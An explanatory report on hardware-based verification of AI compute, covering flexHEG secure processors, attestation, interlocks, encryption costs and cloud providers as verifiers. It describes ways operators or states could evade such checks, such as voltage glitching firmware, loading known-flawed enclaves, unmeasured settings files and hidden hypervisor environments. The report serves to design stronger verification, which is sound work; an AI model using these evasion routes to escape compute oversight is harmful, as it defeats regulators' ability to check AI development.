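# Verifying claims about AI workloads and automating compliance checks on accelerator hardware

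## What a claim about an AI workload is and who needs to believe it

Workload verification means showing an outside party what computation a set of AI chips has carried out, without handing over the software, the data or the model. One family of proposals, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would put a small, auditable secure processor beside each chip. This processor would read a description of the chip's work, check statements about that work and sign a short record of the result. It could also block work that breaks any rules loaded onto it. Chipmakers already sell some of the parts as security features, but nobody has publicly shown a complete system hardened against attack.

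Suppose a data centre operator tells a regulator that its chips serve one approved language model and do nothing else. The regulator cannot simply inspect the model, because it is the operator's most valuable trade secret and a copy held by the government could be stolen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the party making such a claim the prover and the party that needs convincing the verifier. At present the verifier mostly takes the prover's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

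### What goes on in the chip

An accelerator is a chip built for the large matrix calculations of AI. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A stored model is a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To use the model, the operator copies the weights into high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The host computer then sends the accelerator a stream of kernels, small programs that each perform one step, such as multiplying two matrices.

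Inference uses finished weights to answer requests, without changing them. Training runs data through the model, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this a very large number of times. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so it is hard to tell from a single kernel which one is running.

A FLOP, the unit of computational work, is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* FLOP, so multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes roughly 137 billion. The largest training runs exceed 10^25 FLOP, the level at which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

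Verification also relies heavily on two tools from cryptography, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight in a model file changes its fingerprint, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint. With a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

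With these tools, the regulator in the example does not need to keep the model. It can examine the model once, store the hash, and later accept a signed statement that the weights in the chips' memory have that hash. But a signature proves only which key signed the statement. If the operator holds the key, the regulator still has only the operator's word. The key must therefore be stored in hardware that the operator cannot open or reprogram. That hardware also needs a way to prove what it is and what software it has loaded, which engineers call attestation.

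A blunter way to make the operator's statement true is for a manufacturer to fuse the weights of one approved model into the metal of a chip, which could then never run anything else. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, considers this possible in theory but sets it aside because developers change their model designs too often and demand for computing varies too much for such rigid hardware. Most proposals for verification pursue the weaker goal of leaving the chip flexible but making it impossible to run other software on it undetected.

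### Four kinds of claim

The operator's sentence contains several claims. The first is a claim about identity, that the chips hold the approved model. The second is about a property of the work, that the chips serve the model rather than train it further. The third is a negative claim, that the chips do nothing else, and it is by far the hardest part. Regulators also care about how much computation went into a model, a kind of claim the example leaves out.

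Identity is the easiest to check. Someone trustworthy computes a hash over the weights actually in use and compares it with a list. The comparison is exact and reveals nothing about the weights. But an operator who stores the same model at lower numerical precision gets a different hash, and comparing the two hashes doesn't show that the models are nearly the same.

A quantity claim has the form "this model took fewer than X FLOP to train". Counting is simple for one chip but harder when a run spreads over thousands of chips for months, because each chip performs only part of the computation, and the parts have to be added up without double-counting. The proposed remedy is for each secure processor to send a receipt, which is a signed record of the computation so far, with each intermediate result. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, describe how a full account of a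 training run could be reduced, before it reaches the verifier, to "a model with this hash took X FLOP", and then to "a model with this hash took fewer than Y FLOP". They note that a developer could still bring in computation from elsewhere disguised as training data. They think this open problem is likely solvable, for instance if developers keep verifiable records of their data for later inspection, but they do not demonstrate a solution.

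Property claims include "this model had no reinforcement learning" (training that rewards a model for good outcomes) and "the safeguards against misuse were switched on". These claims are hard to check because the hardware handles matrix multiplications and blocks of data, so somebody has to define a term like "safeguard" in terms of operations and data. This looks feasible for some properties. In their 2025 paper, Petrie and colleagues suggest that receipts might in principle show whether a developer used reinforcement learning, though they concede that knowing this may not be very useful. For a property like "safe", no adequate definition exists. Where the translation can't be automated, Petrie and colleagues propose a less private fallback, in which a representative of the verifier reads the detailed records in a controlled room while the prover watches, and leaves with only what they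 can remember.

No single record can support a negative claim, such as "no large training run took place here". The prover has to account for everything the chips did and show that none of it was the forbidden activity. Petrie and colleagues propose that the operator present verified records of all its workloads and show that the FLOP in those records add up to the data centre's total capacity. The interim report adds that a secure processor could also confirm which chips were idle or offline.

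A rough calculation shows how complete these records have to be. Ten thousand accelerators, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in thirty days. If the records explain 60 per cent of that, the unexplained remainder is about 10^25 FLOP, enough in theory for a training run at the EU's threshold. Real jobs run well below a chip's peak rate because processors spend time waiting for data, so an honest operator's records will also leave a gap. The verifier needs some way to distinguish time spent waiting for data from hidden computation. Even complete records cover only the chips that the verifier knows about.

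The order of difficulty from identity to negation is a rule of thumb. A property claim can be easier to establish than a quantity claim if it reduces to an identity claim. For example, it may be simpler to establish that a filter program with hash H processed every reply than to establish the FLOP total for a run that lasted half a year.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the field differently, into compute accounting, workload classification and detailed workload verification. Compute accounting uses signed measurements of how much computation took place to support claims about quantity. Workload classification uses outward signs, such as the number of chips and the pattern of traffic between them, to distinguish AI from other computing, or training from deployment. Detailed workload verification covers the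 properties of a model or its training data, such as whether a dataset contains material on building weapons or whether a developer ran a required safety test.

This scheme divides claims by the instrument needed to verify them. Accounting needs a tamper-resistant meter, classification needs statistics, and detailed verification needs some form of confidential computing, in which hardware keeps code and data secret while they are in use. Identity claims have no category of their own and fit best under detailed verification. Negative claims are demanding because they need all three instruments. Petrie and colleagues use "compute accounting" for the balancing of the books that supports a negative claim, while O'Gara and colleagues use it for the metering alone.

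### Where the proposal came from

In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "on-chip governance" with two functions. Verification would let a chip's user make checkable statements about, for example, the amount of computation or the dataset used in a training run. An operating licence, a key that expires unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews it, would let an authority stop a chip whose owner had obtained it illegally or refused to take part in verification. CNAS pointed out that much of the technology was already in wide use. iPhones use it to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses it to check remotely that chips in its data centres are intact. CNAS also warned that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical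 access to the hardware.

The flexHEG proposal followed in August 2024, based on a concept by David "davidad" Dalrymple. A short document, *Memo* (2024), set two conditions. Any feasible way around the check must permanently disable the device, and rule-makers must be able to change the rules without new hardware. The secure processor would therefore judge compliance by general-purpose computation, so that changing the rules requires only new software. One check it could run is static analysis of a job's compute graph, which lists the job's operations and the blocks of data that pass between them. Static analysis examines the graph before the job runs, for example to work out the maximum number of FLOP the job could use. The *Memo* also included inputs that give the processor context (a secure clock, performance counters, messages from other secure processors), a mechanism that detects tampering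 and disables the chip, and a power source that works offline.

The interim report came out the same month, and its appendix distinguished two approaches that have shaped the discussion since. In "Verifying Claims about Workloads", the chip's owner produces evidence and shows it to someone. In "Automated Compliance with Rules", the secure processor checks the work against the rules and blocks whatever breaks them, so the owner need not tell the regulator anything. Petrie and colleagues liked that automation protects privacy and stops people whom later punishment would not deter. But they noted that it requires the regulator to write a program that can judge any workload anyone may devise, whereas an operator using verification knows its own workload and can arrange it to make the proof easier.

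By April 2025, when the same four people published a three-part report for ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, that burden had changed their view. Part I gives the overview, Part II covers the engineering, and Part III, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers international agreements, again separating those based on verification from those based on rulesets. The original vision was a chip that enforces agreed rules by itself and never reports to anyone. Petrie and colleagues now judged this probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot measure malicious intent, and many safety properties are not defined precisely enough for a machine to test. A system that never reports would also require near-perfect trust in hardware that has seen no real use, so inspectors would have to check the devices occasionally, and they would need a register of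 where the chips are. Petrie and colleagues now treated verification as a full alternative to enforcement, not only a companion to it. They also renamed the secure processor the guarantee processor.

Hardware development has lagged behind the published research. The *Memo* expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering of computation, including the flexHEG design, as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

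### Who might cheat

How strong the hardware has to be depends on who would attack it. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company dodging a regulation. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Plausible examples are, respectively, a domestic firm that the authorities could punish, a state that cheats only if it can stay hidden, and a state that cheats openly.

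The domestic firm has skilled engineers and physical possession of the chips, but inspectors can visit it and a court has power over its assets and executives. Tamper-evidence, meaning that an attack leaves a mark nobody can remove, may well be enough against such an adversary, because the mark leads to a penalty.

A state that cheats covertly has far greater resources, perhaps including a laboratory that can take chips apart layer by layer. The prospect of exposure restrains it, because its rivals would then feel free to break the agreement too. Tamper-evidence still works against such a state, but only if foreign inspectors can see the chips. Ansari argues for this standard by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify how states use nuclear material.

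Evidence of tampering is of little use against a state that cheats openly. The chip has to stop working, so flexHEG designs include enclosures that destroy the keys, and optionally the chip, when someone breaks in. Petrie and colleagues wrote in the interim report that it was unclear whether nation-state attackers could defeat the best existing enclosures, or at what cost per device. Even if these enclosures hold, a state with its own chip factories can go back to making chips without the mechanism.

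A simple game-theoretic model, which Petrie and colleagues summarise in Part I, suggests that states would not openly break an agreement if early detection kept a defector's chance of winning the race at 75 per cent or less, if the parties put the risk of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race at 10 per cent or more, and if they valued victory at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation that counts the existing balance as 1 and both defeat and catastrophe as 0 gives a similar result, since racing yields 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is roughly the value of the existing balance. The result depends heavily on the 75 per cent figure, and so on how quickly verification exposes cheating. It also assumes that governments agree about the danger, which they may not.

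### The cloud provider as verifier

Cloud providers are a simpler candidate for the verifier's job, because they already run the chips that many AI developers rent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they act as intermediaries for the regulator, much as banks do under rules against money laundering. Providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and, if necessary, cut them off. The paper argues that a provider could likely use the billing data and basic technical data it holds on customers' hardware use to tell whether a customer is training a large model or serving one, and how much computation the job has used.

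So within one country, many of the quantity claims and the coarser property claims can be verified without new chips. The finer property claims need more. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not establish what data went into a training run, or whether a particular evaluation took place, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They saw confidential computing as a possible solution. Each provider also sees only its own machines, as Ansari notes, and a customer can split a job among several providers or run it on its own premises.

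Some leading developers own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do, so the firm verifying a claim may be the same firm that made it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its own chips. That closes a legal loophole, but the company would still be reporting on itself. A government can add an independent check on domestic companies through auditors, subpoenas and penalties for false records.

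This backing disappears between rival states because a cloud provider answers to one government. If an American provider certified that no American laboratory had exceeded an agreed limit, Beijing would have to consider that Washington could have ordered the certificate, and Washington would have the same doubt about a Chinese one. Neither would let the other's companies host its most sensitive work. An inspector whom everyone trusted, and who reported only whether each side complied, would solve the problem, but Petrie and colleagues consider such a body extremely difficult to find or create among the major powers and offer the flexHEG device as a substitute.

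The substitute shifts the need for trust to the people who design the secure processor, the factory that makes it and the enclosure around it, all of which both sides would have to examine. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that relies more on guards. States could add its equipment to existing hardware, in principle using off-the-shelf parts. Its security depends on access control and on inspectors who confirm correct wiring and installation, with no deep inspection of the silicon. The better choice depends on how far the two sides distrust each other. Petrie and colleagues accept that if the most relevant states trusted each other enough, less sophisticated methods might make flexHEG unnecessary.

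## Where the secure processor sits and what it can observe

A secure processor can check a claim only against data that reaches it, so its position in the server strongly affects which claims it can check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares the possible positions. One of the machines it considers is Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. Each tray holds four GPUs, two host CPUs and four network interface cards (NICs). The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection, through switches in the same rack, while the NICs carry traffic to other racks. A separate front-end network leads to storage and the internet, and a management network lets the operator monitor the hardware. A secure processor on one of these routes can't observe traffic on the others.

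### Six possible positions

An Nvidia GPU reportedly contains between 10 and 40 small control cores. Some of them power the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver software on the host and can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. The secure processor could therefore be new firmware for a core that the chip already has. No other position would let it observe more, and the readings would be hard to falsify because the signals never leave the chip. The firmware is the weak point because, although the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on it at start-up, an attacker who disturbs the supply voltage during the check can make a chip without the right protection accept firmware that should fail. The manufacturer also has to sign the update. Because the design of these cores is generally a trade secret, outside auditors would struggle to confirm what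 the firmware does, and a government that distrusts the manufacturer would have little reason to believe the result.

The manufacturer could avoid that problem by mounting a chiplet, a small separate die, in the same package as the accelerator. The chiplet's design could be public while the accelerator's stays secret. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending an existing open-source security processor, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. If the chiplet were wired into the path between the accelerator and its memory, it would observe nearly everything except data that stays inside the main die, and an attacker would have to get into the package to alter the signals. But space beside the die is scarce, a component there can slow memory access, and only the accelerator's manufacturer can add the chiplet.

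During training, the high-bandwidth memory holds the weights and the gradients, which are the corrections computed for each weight. A processor inside the memory stack could read both directly, take snapshots and spot-check the accelerator's results. Memory is also simpler than an accelerator and differs less from one product to the next, so one design could serve several chipmakers. This approach would require the memory manufacturers to cooperate. Current stacks have little or no programmable computing power, although Samsung and SK Hynix have been trying to add some to improve efficiency.

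Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising component for outsiders to modify. A modern NIC, such as Nvidia's ConnectX-8, handles 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second and already contains programmable processors and encryption hardware. It can observe the data that passes through it to other servers, and it can read the GPU's memory without involving the CPU, through direct memory access (DMA). The traffic readings are fairly trustworthy because the card handles the traffic itself. The memory readings are less trustworthy because they cross several other components, and a sophisticated operator might substitute false data. The accelerator's manufacturer need not take part, because operators can fit another company's NIC, as Amazon does in its NVL72 systems. Amazon also uses its own Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. The operator's cooperation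 is harder to do without, because large cloud companies have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which would be costly to replace.

Every server also has a management controller, and newer designs put it on a plug-in module that a data centre can swap without replacing the motherboard. The module has little effect on performance, so modifying it would cause the least disruption. It already has access to power readings and might be able to read the accelerator's memory by DMA. However, the workload's data does not pass through it, so it is easier to feed it false readings. A device in a spare expansion slot has the same weakness. As of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing mode also blocked memory reads by third-party devices, which was an obstacle to every DMA-based design.

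The last position, the host CPU, needs no new hardware. Software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that can attest to what it runs, can record the code and data that the host sends to the accelerator. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are developing such records. In EQTY Lab's design, keys held in the CPU and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, together with a session key that signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. Researchers sometimes find ways to break a TEE without touching the hardware, and Nvidia does not claim that its version resists sophisticated physical tampering. The operator can also run other software outside the TEE. This position therefore suits claims about jobs that the operator chooses to record, but it can't show that there were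 no other jobs or block them.

Scale has been another limit. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that Nvidia's early-access implementation worked on a single server but not across several. A year later, Ansari still described workloads on more than one GPU as unsupported, but relied on an earlier flexHEG paper for this, so it is weak evidence about current products. Manufacturers have continued to develop the technology, and Intel (2026) advertises TDX Connect as part of "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads. This protection is meant to keep a customer's workload safe from outsiders. Proving to a regulator what the customer ran is a different task, although it can use the same attestation.

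### What each kind of data can show

The position determines which data the secure processor receives, and each kind of data supports different claims.

| Data source | Claims it can support | What the reading depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | Which weights the chip holds; the model's architecture | A path from memory that the operator cannot falsify |
| Kernels | Which operations the host requested, and how many | The accelerator executing the kernels as sent |
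| Network traffic | How many accelerators worked together; what passed between them | Coverage of every link |
| Performance counters | FLOP totals; use of memory and links | Firmware that the operator cannot alter |
| Power consumption | How hard the chip worked; whether other readings are plausible | A sensor that the operator cannot bypass |

Checking that a chip holds an approved model requires access to its memory contents. A list of kernels would show that the chip received a matrix multiplication, but not which model's weights it used. Verifying claims about large training runs also requires network data, because each accelerator may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, and only the traffic between accelerators reveals that thousands of them are working on one model.

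Performance counters already exist in hardware and could provide a FLOP total. Ansari cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that the H100, an Nvidia GPU from the generation before Blackwell, has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power. Adapting them would be the cheapest route to on-chip metering, but Ansari rates this approach as the weakest against an adversary because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. It might serve a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative cloud providers.

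Power readings carry much less detail but are difficult to falsify without physically modifying the equipment. Petrie and Aarne would use them mainly to identify types of workload and to cross-check other data. If the counters show a nearly idle chip while the power supply delivers close to its maximum, one of the readings is wrong. Combining sources makes cheating harder because the operator has to falsify all of them consistently, but it helps less if several of them pass through the same firmware. An attacker who controls the GPU's firmware could alter both its counters and its record of the kernels, but a separate power sensor would be unaffected.

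### The interlock

If the accelerator's design is secret or too complicated to check, the verifier cannot fully trust what the chip reports about itself. The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the secure processor could still trust its own clock, as well as the information entering and leaving the chip, provided that all of it passes through the secure processor. A component called an interlock provides this access. It sits on the only data path into and out of the accelerator, where the secure processor can inspect or stop traffic.

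The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) gave a narrower example, in which executable instructions had to pass through the secure processor before the accelerator could load them. Petrie and Aarne extend the idea to all data entering or leaving the accelerator, which lets a verifier treat the accelerator as a black box. If the accelerator starts with empty memory and the secure processor logs everything that goes in, the chip must have computed any result from those inputs within the time the secure processor measured. An H100 can perform at most 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, or about 1.2 × 10^17 in a minute. This limit holds even if every report from the chip is false, as long as the verifier knows the chip's true peak speed.

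A chip that stays within the ceiling may still have done something other than what the operator declared. To test for that, the secure processor has to recompute some of the results. The interlock gives it genuine inputs and outputs for this. Because the method requires little knowledge of the accelerator's internals, engineers could also adapt it to a new chip faster and with less information from the manufacturer.

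An interlock can also control which accelerators work together by encrypting the traffic between them. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed procedure, the operator first declares which devices will send data to which others. Each secure processor looks up the public keys of its intended recipients, either in a local table or by asking an external authority for approval. It then generates a random session key, encrypts it separately for each approved recipient, and sends out the encrypted copies. The recipients use the session key to decrypt the data that follows. A device outside the declared group cannot read the traffic, so a rule could limit a training run to a fixed number of chips. Each sender uses one key for all its recipients because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips at once. The drawback is that an attacker who breaks into one recipient can read, and possibly forge, messages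 from every device that sends to it.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says the interlock enables robust verification without having to trust the rest of the hardware. That is true only if the interlock covers the only path. The verifier still has to trust the secure processor and the sealed enclosure, and has to know that no other connection exists. A modified NIC in an NVL72 would not meet this condition for a single GPU, because the 72 GPUs can exchange data over NVLink without using the NICs, and the host CPU sends kernels to the GPUs inside the tray.

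One solution is to enlarge the black box to enclose the whole rack, including NVLink and the host CPUs. The interlock then has to cover only the connections that leave the rack, including the front-end and management networks. But the secure processor can no longer observe what each GPU does, and technicians need access to the rack for repairs. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, or about two for every 72 GPUs, although not every interruption would have required opening a rack.

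*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) extends the same idea to the boundary of the data centre. Equipment there would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out, and the operator would later have to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. The two sides would not need to agree on a trusted processor. The method supplies raw evidence but does not determine whether the declared work complies with any rule.

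Hashing also avoids a storage problem in designs that copy the traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers network taps on individual accelerators or servers, carrying 100 gigabytes to one terabyte per second. Each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in one to ten seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or process the data as it passes. Inspectors would still need to rule out significant data exchanges through other channels.

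### What encryption would cost

Being on the main data path means that the interlock has to keep up with the accelerator, and encryption is the heaviest part of that work. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for AES-GCM, a standard method that both hides data and reveals any alteration. With a 256-bit key, the AES part applies 14 rounds of about four operations each to the data, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The part that detects alterations takes about half as much again, for a total of roughly 75. Dividing by the H100's peak rate gives the share of its computing power that would match the encryption work:

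share = 75 × bandwidth in bytes per second ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| All memory traffic | 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| PCIe, the connection towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |
| One ConnectX-8 NIC | 100 GB/s | about 0.4% |

The first three results are theirs, although their printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake. The NIC result comes from applying the same formula to the card's maximum rate. For a newer accelerator, the share depends on the ratio of bandwidth to computing speed, so it stays the same if both double.

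These are order-of-magnitude estimates of the encryption workload, not predictions of how much slower a model would run. The H100 reaches its peak rate on matrix multiplication, which is a poor match for the operations in AES, so encrypting on the GPU could take more compute than estimated. Dedicated circuits could encrypt more efficiently and with very little delay, since AES-GCM allows the hardware to prepare the keystream before the data arrives. The H100 already encrypts PCIe traffic for confidential computing on a single GPU, which adds some delay.

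Petrie and Aarne also guess that AI developers would accept 1 to 2 per cent extra cost in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with high-level support. If the share of computing power used for encryption roughly tracks cost, developers would tolerate encrypting NVLink under regulation, but would encrypt all memory traffic only with high-level support. Data needs encryption only where it leaves the protected enclosure, so an enclosure that contains both the accelerator and its memory removes the 11 per cent overhead of encrypting memory traffic. An enclosure that contains a whole rack also removes most of the NVLink overhead.

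A protocol that needs less computation would authenticate only a random selection of data blocks and leave the traffic readable. The sender attaches an apparent signature to every block, but only some of the signatures are real, and an attacker doesn't know which. If the recipient checks 1 per cent of blocks, a single altered block escapes notice 99 per cent of the time, but the chance that 500 altered blocks all escape is less than 1 per cent. Random checking therefore works against large-scale falsification but not when a single block matters, as with a message that reports a FLOP total, so Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating such messages. They also warn that random checking makes the security of the whole system much harder to reason about.

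### Building the processor in or adding it later

Integrating the secure processor into the accelerator die gives it the best access to data and the strongest protection. Both parts are printed from the same mask, the template for the chip, so nobody can divert accelerators before the secure processor is added. The interim report nevertheless favoured a separate chip, on the grounds that outsiders could audit it more easily and several accelerator designs could share it. The main risk it identified was that a buyer might obtain accelerators without the secure processor. Cryptographic pairing, in which each accelerator runs only with its own secure processor, could prevent this but requires changing the accelerator.

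Retrofitting means adding or replacing a component after manufacture. It is the only way to put new hardware into accelerators already in use, including those in countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest products. An attacker can separate a retrofitted part from the accelerator more easily than one built in at manufacture, and somebody has to guard the supply chain for longer. Firmware changes are quicker than retrofitting, but they are limited to the physical security the existing chip already has.

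The main argument for retrofitting is how long the alternative would take. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a secure processor to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, though this is a rough figure because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development, based on data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start serious work. Ansari cites an earlier CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment, or 5.5 to eight years in total.

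The replacement period assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing quickly. At the rate Petrie and Aarne cite for Nvidia, about 2.3 times a year, computing power installed before a new generation arrives would fall to about a tenth of the total after 2.7 years and about 4 per cent after 3.9. If growth slows, the old chips matter for longer. They also matter longer for some claims, since an operator claiming that no forbidden training took place has to account for old chips that a developer may no longer want for its largest model.

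### Prototypes and the 2027 target

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG systems ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use the same hardware well into the 2030s. By their estimate, integrated hardware could not meet the 2027 date. If manufacturers had begun in April 2025, modified chips would have replaced the old ones between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Starting in October 2026 moves that to between mid-2030 and late 2034.

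They estimated that retrofitted components or new firmware would take two to four years if integration proved straightforward, so finishing in 2027 was just possible at the time. On the same estimate, an effort starting now would finish between late 2028 and late 2030. Their proposed programme would cost between $10 million and $100 million and would develop a tamper-evident enclosure, a NIC-based interlock and software to check workloads automatically. They estimated that designing an open-source secure processor alone would take 10 to 40 person-years.

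The published prototypes are far simpler than the proposed system. In August 2024 the interim report described a proof of concept being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, an external meter rather than an interlock, that takes high-resolution power measurements.

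Ansari's April 2026 rating of on-chip metering, flexHEG and workload attestation in TEEs corresponds to levels 2 and 3 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Ansari chose the more cautious rating wherever sources disagreed. Remote attestation built on existing commercial TEEs rates higher, at levels 4 to 6, where the remaining work is engineering rather than fundamental research. Only coarser methods, such as cloud billing records and power monitoring for large facilities, are rated as deployable now.

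Even the optimists' plans stop short of mass production. IFP proposes a three-year programme, funded at around $30 million, to reach levels 5 to 6, meaning a prototype that works in a realistic environment. The person who wrote IFP's essay also worked on the flexHEG reports and so has an interest in presenting the goal as achievable. If the programme began today, industry would receive the results in late 2029, and manufacturers would then still have to develop a product and install it. A regulator that wants hardware evidence in 2027 will have to rely on the attestation features that chips already have.

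## How the secure processor proves its own integrity

A secure processor's signed statement is useful only if the verifier knows that a genuine device signed it and that the device was running the expected software. Attestation provides evidence of both. Today's server CPUs and GPUs offer it, and a purpose-built secure processor would follow much the same steps.

### Attestation step by step

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the factory fuses this key into every Blackwell GPU and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. The manufacturer also signs a certificate for the matching public key. Without it, a signature would show only that some unknown key had produced it.
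2. When the chip powers on, it runs start-up code that nobody can change. Secure boot then loads only firmware that carries the manufacturer's valid signature. Chips with rollback protection also refuse old versions, which may have known flaws.
3. Each layer of software measures the next one, meaning that it computes a hash of that layer before handing over control. The chip adds each hash to a register by the rule *new value* = H(*old value* ‖ H(*layer*)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The final value depends on every layer and on the loading order, and later software can't rewind it to hide an earlier layer.
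4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
5. The chip signs a report containing the nonce, the register values and its firmware version. Because the nonce is new, the operator can't pass off an old report as a current one.
6. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of software it is willing to accept. If everything matches, it can release secrets to the device, such as the key that decrypts a model.

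*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that secure boot and attestation need different protection. Secure boot needs only the manufacturer's public key, which anyone may read but which must not be altered. Attestation needs a private key that stays secret for as long as the chip is in use, because anyone who extracts it can forge reports. Both also rely on the start-up code. Building that code into the hardware makes it hard for attackers to alter but also hard for the manufacturer to patch, so Ruiloba Portilla recommends keeping it as small and simple as possible.

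When somebody finds a flaw in an approved program, the verifier has to remove that version's reference values from its list. Otherwise an operator can deliberately load the flawed version, pass attestation and then exploit the flaw. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, calls this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack.

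Nvidia runs an online service that makes the comparison in the last step. Under its terms, Nvidia collects attestation data and may collect IP addresses and the certificates that identify a customer's GPU. A government that doesn't want an American company to have this information could make the comparison itself, using the local verifier listed in Nvidia's release notes. It would still depend on Nvidia's certificates to tell a real GPU from a fake one.

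### What the report proves

A valid report supports only the claim that a device with a certified key loaded software with the listed hashes. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements usually describe the launch, which may have been weeks earlier. The report does not show what the software later did with its inputs. A chat service could truthfully attest to a program that stores every conversation, and the user would find out only by reading the program's code.

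The measurements also have to cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. MIRI's essay cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which Trail of Bits, a security company, stressed the danger of leaving feature flags, environment variables and launch options unmeasured. For example, if a secure processor read its FLOP limit from an unmeasured settings file, the operator could raise the limit from 10^25 to 10^27 without changing the report.

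Even a complete measurement may not identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program inside the protected environment be a general loader that works with many models. Its hash is then the same whichever model it loads, so the weights need a separate check.

A hash is also useful only if the verifier can connect it to source code that it has read. The strongest method is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and gets an identical file. Where this isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, or relying on a version that a third party has built and checked. If one side controls the build and nobody checks it, the others can't rule out hidden additions.

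A report covers only one protected environment, not the whole machine. The hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, could start a second environment that runs a different model and sends the verifier nothing. The example in MIRI's essay is a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second. If the operator hides 1 per cent of that capacity, the hidden work reaches 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in just under four months.

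### GPU confidential computing in 2026

A TEE in the CPU is not enough to protect an AI workload, because most of the computation happens on the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend protection to the accelerator. With native support, the accelerator has its own TEE. It receives encrypted weights and inputs, decrypts them only in its private memory, encrypts the output and attests to its own state. The bridged design is for accelerators that lack these features or whose operators don't use them. Either the hardware gives the CPU's TEE exclusive access to the accelerator, or the TEE covers the whole virtual machine. Data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted in this design, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it is not completely secure.

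The bridged design has a further drawback for verification, because any evidence about the accelerator has to come from the CPU. With native support, the problem is that the accelerator turns off its debugging and measurement features during the computation to prevent leaks. These include the performance counters that could supply a FLOP total. A chip that has to be both confidential and metered would need a counter that only the secure processor can read.

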